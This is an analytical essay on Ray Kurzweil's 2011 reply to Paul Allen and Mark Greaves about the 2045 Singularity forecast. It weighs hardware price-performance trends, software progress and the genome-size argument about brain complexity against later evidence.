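# Ray Kurzweil's "Don't Underestimate the Singularity": his 2011 reply to Paul Allen and Mark Greaves

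## What did Allen and Greaves argue, and how did Kurzweil's reply begin?

On 12 October 2011, MIT Technology Review published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and funded a brain science research institute in Seattle, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for Allen's company Vulcan. They disputed a forecast by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, that machine intelligence would transform human life in about 2045. Kurzweil defended his forecast in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, which the magazine published on 19 October.

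### The forecast

Kurzweil gave the theory behind the forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which defines the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it stands for an infinite value, but Kurzweil adds that the growth rates would stay finite and only look infinite to people with today's minds. In his account, intelligence that improves itself drives the change. Scientists whose thinking had become mostly nonbiological would find ways to think faster and better, then use those gains to find further improvements.

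Kurzweil uses the law of accelerating returns to explain how civilization gets that far. He treats technology as an evolutionary process, in which people use the methods from one stage to build the next. He argues that progress therefore grows exponentially, with a measure such as computing speed per dollar multiplying by a constant factor in each unit of time. Success also attracts money and effort, which raises the growth rate. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and Kurzweil says another then replaces it. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

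He then extended the claim from computers to all technology, whose rate of progress he believed doubles every decade. If we calculate each decade's progress at the rate reached by its end, the twenty-first century holds 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, which fits the "twenty thousand years" in the essay. This figure is much less certain than the one for computers because it depends on a judgement about how often fundamental changes of method occur, and nobody can count those the way they count instructions per second.

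Kurzweil gave the date of 2045 in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). AI Impacts, a group that researches forecasts about AI, reconstructed his arithmetic in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil puts the total capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new hardware would roughly equal the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's new hardware would have a billion times humanity's capacity. Kurzweil places the Singularity at this later point, but AI Impacts could not see why a profound disruption would not happen earlier.

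That calculation covers only hardware. Kurzweil knew he also needed software, and he wrote elsewhere in the book that the software of intelligence was "even more critical". He expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its principles of operation well enough to reproduce them in a machine. Allen and Greaves directed most of their article at this part of the forecast.

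### The case against 2045

Allen and Greaves first questioned whether Kurzweil's law could predict future progress, since it describes past rates that may not continue. But their main argument would hold even if computers kept improving forever. Faster machines would run today's programs more quickly without making them more capable. For machines to surpass people, they would need much more capable software, and Allen and Greaves thought that writing it would first require a science of human cognition, which had barely begun.

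AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarizes the argument step by step and lists three possible sources for the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a duplicate of a brain, or an equivalent that engineers build from scratch. Allen and Greaves held that none would be ready by 2045.

Allen and Greaves argued that neuroscience would have to accelerate massively for us to understand the brain in time, and they saw no sign of this happening. Insights in the field arrive irregularly, and some force researchers to reopen questions that had seemed settled. Their examples included long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons through use), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and the brain's ability to rewire itself.

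Allen and Greaves argued that copying the brain would still require understanding it. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a full diagram of a bird's anatomy would not enable a programmer to simulate flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected the next day that a sufficiently detailed scan could run as a working model even if nobody knew why it worked. He granted that the scan must capture the brain's activity over time as well as its structure, and he expected scanners to manage both. His objection depends on that expectation being right, because if scanners fall short, the modeller has to supply the missing behaviour from theory, which requires understanding the brain. Kurzweil did not make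 Cannon's argument, and said in his reply that he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain without understanding its functions.

Allen and Greaves judged that AI research was far from building an equivalent of human intelligence from scratch and that its progress was not speeding up exponentially. As one example of what a machine could not do, they cited inferring that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In a LessWrong discussion of the article, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter replied that a machine able to draw that inference would probably not be far from general intelligence. The commenter also thought Allen was too attached to replicating human intelligence as a precondition. Later progress has contradicted the article on this point. Language models now make such inferences routinely, and their developers achieved this by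 training large networks on text, without first acquiring the deep science of cognition that Allen and Greaves had called a requirement.

All three judgements rest on what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become, so each step is harder than the last. Allen and Greaves thought the brain was an extreme case. A computer consists of billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and experience have, in their words, "individually refined" every structure and circuit in the brain. Closer study therefore reveals more variation, which adds to the work remaining.

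In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling found the idea convincing and extended it to cancer and macroeconomics, where he thought researchers make a good deal of progress until complexity slows them down. One reader objected that the heavens were hopelessly complex until Newton simplified them. Another answered that Newton had exposed complexity nobody had suspected. Both descriptions are reasonable, which makes the brake less useful for forecasting. A science can raise more questions every year and still provide a few simple principles that are enough for engineers to build with. Allen and Greaves gave good reasons to expect the questions to multiply, but much weaker reasons to think engineers must wait for the answers.

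Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity of this kind "might one day occur", but thought it would be "a very long time coming". Both sides therefore accept that machines could surpass people, and they disagree about when. Their argument is about how fast the relevant knowledge is growing and how much of it is still missing.

AI Impacts criticized Allen and Greaves for using only qualitative remarks to support their controversial claims, that brain science and AI are moving too slowly to bring about the singularity by 2045. A field may be slow and have far to go, and still reach a given point by a given year. People with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen and Greaves, so AI Impacts left the question open and asked for comparable measures of progress in both fields. AI Impacts made a related complaint about Kurzweil's book, saying that he argues software is developing "fast"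 in some sense but doesn't compare it with hardware or give a figure in years. That is too harsh, because Kurzweil does give figures. He estimates that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, against about one year for processing power per dollar, and that the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year. But these figures measure the output of programmers and the sharpness of instruments, not how much of the understanding needed for human-level software is still missing. Allen and Greaves didn't measure that either, so the two sides had no common measure of progress.

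### The charge that Allen had not read the book

Kurzweil begins by observing that Allen adapted the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, yet "it appears that he has not actually read the book". The article cites only one of Kurzweil's works, the 2001 essay, and does not respond to the book's arguments. Kurzweil then says that he wrote the book specifically to answer criticisms of the essay and of his earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Critics had argued that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would end, that software was not keeping up with hardware, that the brain was too complicated, and that software could never reproduce some of the brain's capabilities.

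Whether Allen had read the book is more than a missing citation can prove. He and Greaves were at least acquainted with its conclusion, since 2045 is the date that Kurzweil derives in it. The more useful test is whether the book already contains answers to what they said, and to a large extent it does. In its ninth chapter, "Response to Critics", Kurzweil takes up fourteen objections. Several of them, such as the likelihood of government regulation or the claim that neurons exploit quantum effects, have nothing to do with Allen and Greaves. Three match their article closely:

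- Exponential trends run out. Kurzweil agrees that they do, but puts the physical limits of computation so far off that the Singularity comes first. When a particular technology is exhausted, he expects another to succeed it.
- Software lags behind hardware. He replies that software is improving too, though more slowly, and that reverse-engineering the brain offers a definite plan for the rest.
- The brain is too intricate to model. Here he answers the biologist Thomas Ray and the neuroscientist Anthony Bell, who had made much the same point about neural detail as Allen and Greaves. He argues that simple rules, applied over and over, can produce great apparent complexity, and that the genome holds a manageable amount of design information.

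Allen and Greaves could have found Kurzweil's answer to the first of these objections without the book. In the 2001 essay, which they did cite, he had already predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and argued that computing would go on improving by other means. They remarked that such laws work until they don't, but did not mention his answer. They did not make the last objection on Kurzweil's list, that software can never reproduce some capacities of the brain, and it conflicts with their concession that a singularity may come.

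The chapter has no separate section on the complexity brake. In it, Kurzweil argues about how complicated the brain is, while Allen and Greaves were arguing about how the difficulty of understanding it changes as the work advances. Kurzweil (2006) came closer to their point in a talk on brain scanning, where he discussed the writer Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that a brain may always be slightly too simple to understand itself. He replied that researchers were already producing accurate mathematical models of particular regions. That is a good answer to the claim that there is an absolute barrier, since every successful model is evidence against one, but a poor answer to the complexity brake, which allows any number of partial successes and implies only that later ones will be harder.

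Even where the chapter does contain a reply, the reply may be wrong. In the section on software, Kurzweil expected detailed models and simulations of all the brain's several hundred regions within twenty years, or by about 2025. Neuroscientists have not produced them. Allen and Greaves were entitled to doubt that schedule in 2011 whether or not they had read it, but they would have helped their readers more by citing it and explaining what was wrong with it. A post on the blog Al Fin, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), went further and suggested that Kurzweil was simply assuming that because difficult problems had been solved in the past, all difficult problems would be solved in the future. Its author wondered whether this was unfair. It was, because Kurzweil had named a method and set a timetable that could prove wrong, whereas a general faith in progress can't be tested.

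Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued over whether Kurzweil should have opened this way. His defenders thought the complaint legitimate. One wrote that anyone who challenges a well-known and long-debated thesis should assume its author has already addressed the obvious objections; the critic may find the answers inadequate, but should not write as if there were none. Another thought Allen was a fair target because he had attacked Kurzweil so directly, even in his choice of title.

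One commenter criticized the opening using the essayist and investor Paul Graham's scale for ranking forms of disagreement, which runs from name-calling at the bottom to refuting an opponent's central point at the top. The commenter put Kurzweil's first three paragraphs near the bottom because they criticize how Allen presented his case without addressing whether it is true, and added that calling an argument old does not show that it is false. The commenter placed the later paragraphs in the upper levels and thought the reply would have been stronger without its opening.

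The critic had the better of this exchange. Kurzweil's complaint gives a reader cause to think less of the article as a contribution to an existing debate, and on the evidence of the chapter it is mostly deserved. It has no bearing on whether 2045 is too early. For that Kurzweil needed the arguments in the rest of his reply:

- The law of accelerating returns can be reliable without being a law of physics, much as a gas behaves predictably although its molecules do not.
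- As one computing technology nears its limit, researchers come under pressure to develop the next, so the overall trend outlasts each of them.
- Software has improved along with hardware.
- The genome is too small to specify a separate design for every circuit, so the brain's design must contain a great deal of repetition.
- Brain scanning can reveal methods that are useful in AI, without anyone having to copy a whole brain.

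## Is the law of accelerating returns a law, and does it cover software?

Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil agreed that it is not a physical law but denied that this mattered. He replied that most scientific laws, such as those of thermodynamics, describe regularities that emerge from many smaller events. Physicists can predict the properties of a gas very precisely even though they can't predict the path of any one molecule. In the extract that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reproduces, he compares technology projects to the molecules. Each project is unpredictable, but together they follow "remarkably predictable paths" in capacity and in price-performance, which is how much computation a fixed sum of money buys.

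### How far the gas analogy holds

The analogy does explain why a total can be steadier than its parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules that move almost independently, so their deviations mostly cancel and the average strays by less than one part in a hundred billion. The average of a hundred independent technology projects would stray by about ten per cent, and real projects are not independent, because they rely on the same few manufacturers and investors. Kurzweil's graphs also don't show averages. His 2024 graph, for example, plots the best price-performance achieved at each date, so a single product can set a point on the curve.

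The analogy cannot explain why the curve should rise at any particular rate. Physicists derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules and the statistics of large numbers, so they know when the law will hold. Kurzweil has a mechanism, since people use each generation of tools to design the next, but it does not imply that computing per dollar must double every year rather than every five, or that it must keep doubling. A Hacker News commenter made a similar objection in 2011, writing that human innovation has no underlying principles as certain and universal as those of physics, and that nothing in Kurzweil's evidence justified the word "law".

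The law is therefore an observed trend, and its credibility depends on its record. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that computation per dollar had grown a trillion-fold in a century, and that the Great Depression and the world wars did not show up on the graph. A trend that has survived such shocks is good evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about the next few decades. In the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter pointed out that a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, looks exponential until it starts to slow. The commenter thought the other arguments for superhuman AI were far more significant than projected curves. Another wrote that fewer people on the site believed in Kurzweil's schedule than in the God of the Bible. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*,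 accepts Moore's law as real but argues that physical reality cannot sustain repeated doubling indefinitely.

### From the 1890 census to the sixth paradigm

Kurzweil replied to Allen's objection that such laws work "until they don't" by saying that Allen had confused a computing paradigm, or one hardware technology, with the progress of computing as a whole. In the 1950s engineers improved computers by shrinking vacuum tubes, until they could not make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. As that limit came into view, "research pressure grew for the next paradigm". Kurzweil counts five paradigms so far: electromechanical calculators like those that processed the 1890 US census, relay machines like those that broke German codes in the Second World War, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which are the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

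The science writer Adam Becker (2025), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, calls this sequence cherry-picked because it leaves out earlier aids to calculation, from the abacus to Charles Babbage's analytical engine, which do not fit the trend. His better objection is that the need for a new paradigm doesn't guarantee that one will arrive. Human top speed rose exponentially for more than a century as cars, aeroplanes and rockets took over from steam trains. In May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 24,816 miles an hour, and nobody had gone faster by the time Becker wrote. Someone in 1969 could have used Kurzweil's argument about paradigms to predict, wrongly, that top speed would keep rising exponentially.

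In 2009 Kurzweil forecast that integrated circuits would reach their limit by about 2020, when the key features on a chip would be around four nanometres across, and that three-dimensional molecular computing would take over. He said scientists at Intel expected the crossover during the 2010s. Computers still run on silicon integrated circuits, and the carbon nanotubes that Kurzweil favoured have not replaced them.

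Kurzweil was partly right about the third dimension. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer and Intel board member whom Becker interviewed, says that manufacturers are now stacking transistors and chips, which should keep the number of transistors in a package growing exponentially until the end of this decade. But she adds that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations, which is a difficulty for Kurzweil because his law concerns how much computing a dollar buys.

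### Computing per dollar since 2005

A dollar can still buy more computation if designers make better use of each transistor, and the amount it buys has kept growing. Kurzweil reported in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which means a doubling about every sixteen months. He concluded that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The New Republic's review of the book, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, agreed that many of his long-range claims about computing power "have landed on dimes". The reviewer was less impressed by his confidence about energy supplies and his trust in the governments and companies that would control the technology.

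Kurzweil's earlier forecasts were less accurate. By 2001 he was saying that computing per dollar doubled about every year, and he expected the growth rate itself to rise. Yearly doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied it by about 262,000, 23 times the increase he reports. In the Computer History Museum interview he also forecast that by 2019, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the computing needed to simulate a human brain.

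Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, can test this. Epoch measures chips in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on the average AI chip sold bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. That is a seventh of Kurzweil's figure, six years after his deadline, even if we generously count every bit-operation as a full calculation. The most cost-effective chip Epoch lists, a Google processor priced at roughly what Google pays to have it made, reached about a third of Kurzweil's figure.

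The growth is still exponential. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Older estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* include doubling times of 2.3 and 4.4 years. Kurzweil was right that the trend would outlast many predictions of its end, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking as he expected.

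This makes a large difference to the 2045 date. Kurzweil's arithmetic requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. To get there, the amount it bought at the end of 2025 must double 36 times. At 1.7 years per doubling, that would take until the late 2080s. Finishing by 2045 would require a doubling about every six months. Machines might transform human life with far less hardware, but then the 2045 date would no longer follow from the curve.

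The recent data also look less like a gas than Kurzweil's analogy suggests. Performance per dollar barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then grew at a rate of roughly a doubling per year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, which received most of the spending. Buyers also got most of their extra computation by spending more. Over the same three years, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about sixteenfold, from $4 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose two and a half times. These figures use purchase prices, which exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts a similar measure for the graphics chips used in AI, leaves out the same expenses, so neither series can settle the reviewer's worry about energy.

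Becker argues that even Moore's law is an example of diminishing returns. The number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, but economists at Stanford and MIT found that maintaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Becker is right about the returns to research, but Kurzweil's curve measures what the buyer gets. That can keep growing at the same rate even as improvements get harder to find, provided that research effort keeps growing too. An eighteenfold increase over 43 years is about 7% a year. People cannot sustain that growth in research effort forever, and Kurzweil's theory is that machines will eventually supply it.

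### What the planning problem shows about software

Allen and Greaves's main argument was about software, so better hardware would not answer it. Kurzweil, who had heard earlier critics call software "stuck in the mud", replied with an example from Martin Grötschel, a German mathematician who works on optimization. Grötschel considered a production planning problem solved by linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are linear formulas. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003.

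There are about 43 million minutes in 82 years, so the solution had become 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and the remaining factor of 43,000 to better algorithms. Over the fifteen years, the software therefore improved faster than the hardware, with algorithms doubling in speed about once a year and processors about once every eighteen months.

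The example disproves the claim that software never improves at such rates. But it is weak evidence of how fast software improves in general, because one problem may be exceptional, and it is no evidence about whether programs become more intelligent. The 2003 program gave the same kind of answer as the 1988 program, only faster. Mathematicians knew exactly what a correct solution was, so they could concentrate on reaching it quickly. In 2011 nobody could specify what a program must do to understand a conversation, and Allen and Greaves were asking where that knowledge would come from.

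Grötschel's example is more relevant to AI today, because developers have found that language models become more capable when trained with more computation. A method that achieves the same result with less computation therefore also lets developers build a better model for the same money. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance from language models fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Chips improved much less over that period, so better hardware can explain only a small part of the fall. The rest is not a pure measure of software progress, because stronger competition also lowers prices and the fall differed widely between tasks.

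More computation does not automatically bring proportionate gains in ability. Becker cites a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in weather prediction, protein folding, chess and Go. If this holds for AI in general, the exponential growth in computing power that Kurzweil describes would produce steady progress, and only better methods could accelerate it.

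### Machines that learn

Kurzweil's second answer on software was that programmers no longer had to write all of it. He said that Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, had acquired most of its knowledge by reading documents, and that Google's self-driving cars were learning from experience on the road. He expected machines to reach human level by the end of the 2020s.

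In 2024, Kurzweil explained more fully why learning is important. Programmers who write a system as a set of rules have to consider how the rules interact, and n rules have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations. Ten rules have 1,023, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Even if very few combinations cause trouble, each new rule eventually creates more errors than it fixes. Kurzweil calls this the complexity ceiling. His example is Cyc, whose staff have been writing down common-sense facts, such as that a dropped egg will break, since 1984. Developers of a neural network avoid this problem by giving it examples and adjusting the strengths of its connections until its answers improve, instead of writing the rules themselves. Kurzweil says this "allows you to solve problems without understanding them".

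Experts often failed to foresee what this method could do. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studies AI and cognitive science at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest tasks for a machine, and estimated that it was at least twenty years away. By Kurzweil's account, Google presented a system the next month that could do it. In 1999, and again in 2005 and 2024, Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date when people would be unable to tell a machine's written conversation from a human's. In a 2018 survey, AI experts' combined forecast for human-level machines was about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched Kurzweil's date.

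When Kurzweil restated his forecast in 2024, he could list programs that wrote essays, passed bar exams and diagnosed cancer, and language models that turned ordinary instructions into computer code. The ability to write code matters most to his theory because a machine that has it can help build its successor.

Some early readers saw that AI might not need the brain as a model. They included the LessWrong commenter who thought Allen too attached to replicating human intelligence, and Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog NextBigFuture. They were right, and this weakens Allen and Greaves's case more than any graph of computing power does, because the complexity brake could delay AI only if engineers had to wait for neuroscientists.

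It also counts against Kurzweil. In the Computer History Museum interview, he based his date of 2029 on having models of the whole brain by then. If machines reach human level on schedule, they will have done so without the models he thought would make it possible. But he was less committed than Allen and Greaves to the idea that AI depends on understanding the brain. In the same interview, he said researchers had already made a lot of progress in AI without looking inside the brain.

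## Does the size of the genome show that the brain's design is manageable?

Kurzweil's plan to learn from the brain would be hopeless if every part of the brain had its own design. Allen and Greaves came close to saying that every part does when they wrote that evolution and experience had individually refined each circuit. Kurzweil called this "simply impossible". In the extract that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reproduces, he argues that so many separate designs would take hundreds of trillions of bytes of information. But a brain grows from a genome, so the information needed to specify it before it learns anything can't exceed the information in the genome, which he puts at "tens of millions of bytes".

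### The arithmetic

Kurzweil's larger figure is about right. The human brain has around 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them, according to Scientific American. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, a little under five bytes, so a list of where every synapse leads would take up about 460 trillion bytes. An estimate based on real wiring data is similar. Scheffer and colleagues mapped 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, and the resulting graph takes up 26 million bytes, according to *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology*. At the same number of bytes per synapse, a graph of the human brain would take up 130 trillion bytes.

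The full list of the brain's connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so each takes two bits to record. That makes six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million.

Kurzweil then reduces his estimate of the genome's data further. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers quotes a press report of the calculation from a 2010 talk by Kurzweil. The calculation uses lossless compression, which rewrites data in fewer bytes so that the original can be recovered exactly, to reduce 800 million bytes to 50 million. About half of the compressed data describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

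Kurzweil's figures for the useful information in the genome have varied a good deal. Edge's *One Half an Argument* gives 23 million bytes, and in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* he said that "routine data compression" would reduce the genome to this size, at a ratio of about 30 to 1. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) gives 12 million, and his 2005 book gives 30 to 100 million. These look like rough estimates rather than the output of a compression program.

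No known program can losslessly compress the genome to anywhere near Kurzweil's 50 million bytes. The best DNA compressors need roughly 1.6 bits per base, which saves about a fifth and leaves around 600 million bytes. Kurzweil was relying on repeats such as Alu, a sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times in the genome. But the copies have mutated separately over millions of years, and a lossless record has to keep every difference. Science 2.0 objected that Kurzweil thought repeated sequences were unimportant, but that objection is weaker, because lossless compression would preserve them all.

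Kurzweil could also get close to his number by counting only the DNA that natural selection preserves. Comparisons between species suggest that this is roughly a tenth of the human genome, or 75 million of its 750 million bytes. This is a reasonable estimate of how much of the genome matters, but it leaves out the rest of the DNA, so it depends on biologists being right about which parts do nothing.

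Kurzweil didn't need to compress the genome to answer Allen and Greaves, because even 750 million bytes is far too little to give each circuit its own design. Compression matters only to his further claim that the design is small enough to manage, and a larger figure weakens that claim only moderately. At his own rate of 25 bytes to a line, 600 million bytes is 24 million lines of code, a very large program but one that a big company could maintain.

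The more serious gap in the genome argument is that it doesn't cover experience, which Allen and Greaves had named along with evolution. What a brain learns doesn't have to pass through the genome, so experience could refine every circuit separately. Kurzweil agreed that learning adds a great deal of information and replied that AI systems learn too. That is a good answer for someone building a machine, but it is less helpful to a neuroscientist studying an adult brain, who sees the design and the results of learning mixed together. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes Kurzweil's claim that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". A hundred million times 50 million bytes is 5,000 trillion bytes, which fits his estimate in *The Intelligent Universe* of everything a brain contains. So he is comparing a brain full of learned material with the design of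 one that has learned nothing.

### The dispute with PZ Myers

Kurzweil had already defended this argument in August 2010, after Myers attacked the press report. Myers's main objection was that the genome does not contain the brain's design. It contains molecular tools and regulatory sequences that make cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain emerges as billions of cells interact. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. To understand what RHEB does, biologists had to find out by experiment how it affects other proteins, because they could not work this out from its sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to describe all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence. He was right, although DeepMind's AlphaFold did learn to predict the folded shapes of most proteins, which Myers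 had listed as an unsolved first step.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from its DNA. He had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's design was less complex than people supposed, and said researchers would reverse-engineer it by studying brains. He also corrected the report's claim that he had promised success in one decade, when he had said two.

In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers accepted that Kurzweil did not plan to decode the genome, but still rejected the genome's size as a limit on the complexity of the brain's design. Myers argued that if a seed of information starts a process and later interactions keep adding information, we cannot determine how complex the result will be by measuring the seed. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that little information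 is needed to create Microsoft Word.

This comparison helps Kurzweil more than it hurts him. Programmers wrote Word and added it to the computer from outside, much as experience adds knowledge to a brain, and Kurzweil had excluded such knowledge from the start. To show that the design itself contains trillions of bytes, Myers would have to identify another source that supplies them to a developing embryo. Interactions between cells can produce very complicated results, but complicated results don't always contain much information. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, and anyone who has the program can reproduce them.

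A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed* put this more exactly. The algorithmic information in an object is the length of the shortest program that will produce it, and the commenter argued that the genome sets an upper limit on this quantity for an embryo's brain. Chance events during development can add detail beyond the limit, but this detail is random and so not part of the design. Another participant objected that a protein's form also depends on the chemistry of the cell and the laws of physics. This matters in practice because a programmer who wanted to grow a brain from its genome on a computer would have to simulate the chemistry that a living cell already has. The laws are short to write down, but applying them to every molecule in an embryo is far beyond any computer.

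The neurologist Steven Novella assessed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) and sided more with Myers. Kurzweil had written of the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment", and Novella replied that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. He concluded that Kurzweil underestimated how much information development adds. But he thought Myers had been too harsh. He also expected scientists to model the brain eventually, though he refused to guess when.

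Novella is right about development, and his point does blur the line between design and learning. It doesn't remove the limit, because the inputs he lists are common. Any child gets light, gravity and speech, and engineers can supply a machine with pictures and recordings. The rules by which a brain turns those inputs into working circuits are harder to get. They are in the genome, and nobody knows how to read them there.

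### Finding and understanding a short description

Kurzweil wrote that 50 million bytes was "a level of complexity we can handle". The limit set by the genome does not establish this, because a thing can have a short description that nobody can find. Cryptographers, for instance, use 32-byte keys to generate billions of digits that look random, and someone who sees only the digits has no practical way to recover the key. Biologists, by contrast, already have the whole genome. But it describes how to grow a brain inside an embryo, and an AI developer needs a description of how a grown brain works.

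Recent research on the "genomic bottleneck" is more encouraging for Kurzweil. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses this term for the constraint that a small genome places on a large brain. The genome can't list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for making them. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea by training a small artificial neural network to stand in for the genome. Given the labels of two neurons in a larger network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The small network could be hundreds of times smaller than the list of connections it replaced, and the larger networks it generated sometimes performed almost as well before any training as fully trained ones did. So compact rules can encode ability, and ordinary training methods can find them. But the researchers had a great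 advantage over anyone studying the brain, because they had complete access to their networks and could score every attempt on a well-defined task.

Researchers may have a short description of something and still not understand it. *The Genomic Code* (2024), by Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney, compares the genome to a generative model, the kind of AI system that produces images from a compressed code. In such a model no single number stands for a nose or an ear, because each number affects many features and each feature depends on many numbers. Mitchell and Cheney think genes relate to the body in the same way, and that evolution encodes the information and development decodes it. If they are right, Kurzweil can still claim that the genome's size limits the complexity of the brain's design, but Myers is also right that biologists will not learn how the brain works by reading its DNA.

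In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how well neuroscientists' methods work on a small design. They applied the methods to a simulated chip from an early computer. The chip had about 3,500 transistors and ran games such as Donkey Kong, and engineers understand it completely. The analyses found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information, even with a complete wiring diagram and perfect recordings of every transistor. This suggests that a small design is not necessarily easy to work out.

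Biology isn't always so opaque. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, describes how the book changed the reviewer's mind. The reviewer used to believe that organisms had no structure people could understand, since they did not evolve to be understood, but Alon's book shows many simple circuits that do recognizable jobs in real cells. This is evidence that parts of the brain may be understandable too, but finding out requires studying them, because the number of bytes in the genome can't settle the question.

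### Repetition and the pancreas

In 2011, Kurzweil used "redundancy" to explain how such a small genome could produce a brain with 100 trillion connections. He wrote that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, and that the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, has billions of repeated patterns. The genome would only have to specify each kind of module once, with rules for repeating it. In *One Half an Argument*, he had also written that much of the initial wiring is random and that the connections then organize themselves as the person encounters the world.

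He used the pancreas to explain why this should make the brain easier to understand. Islet cells in the pancreas help control blood sugar. To model a pancreas, it is enough to understand one islet cell thoroughly, work out its basic function and extend the model to a large group of them, without reproducing every cell.

The neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman uses almost the same example in *Connectomics* to make the opposite point. A kidney consists of many filtering units called nephrons, and someone who understands one nephron understands the kidney. Lichtman says the brain is unlike any other organ in this respect. Its regions have different functions, cell types and wiring, so "you actually have to understand every little piece".

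Kurzweil himself had said something similar in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, where he described the brain as hundreds of regions with different neurons and different principles of operation, and warned against thinking of it as one organ. By 2013, in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he was emphasizing the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up about 80% of the human brain, and saying that all of it runs the same algorithm. He acknowledged that this went against much of neuroscience. The two statements are compatible if the neocortex is uniform and the other regions are not, but then the comparison with the pancreas applies only to the neocortex.

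Kurzweil's best evidence for a uniform neocortex comes from people blind from birth. In Marketplace's *Ray Kurzweil on the surprising simplicity of the human brain* (2013), he says that the region that normally detects simple visual features handles high-level concepts in them instead. This suggests that the same tissue can learn very different tasks, but it also supports Novella, because what the region does depends on the input it receives.

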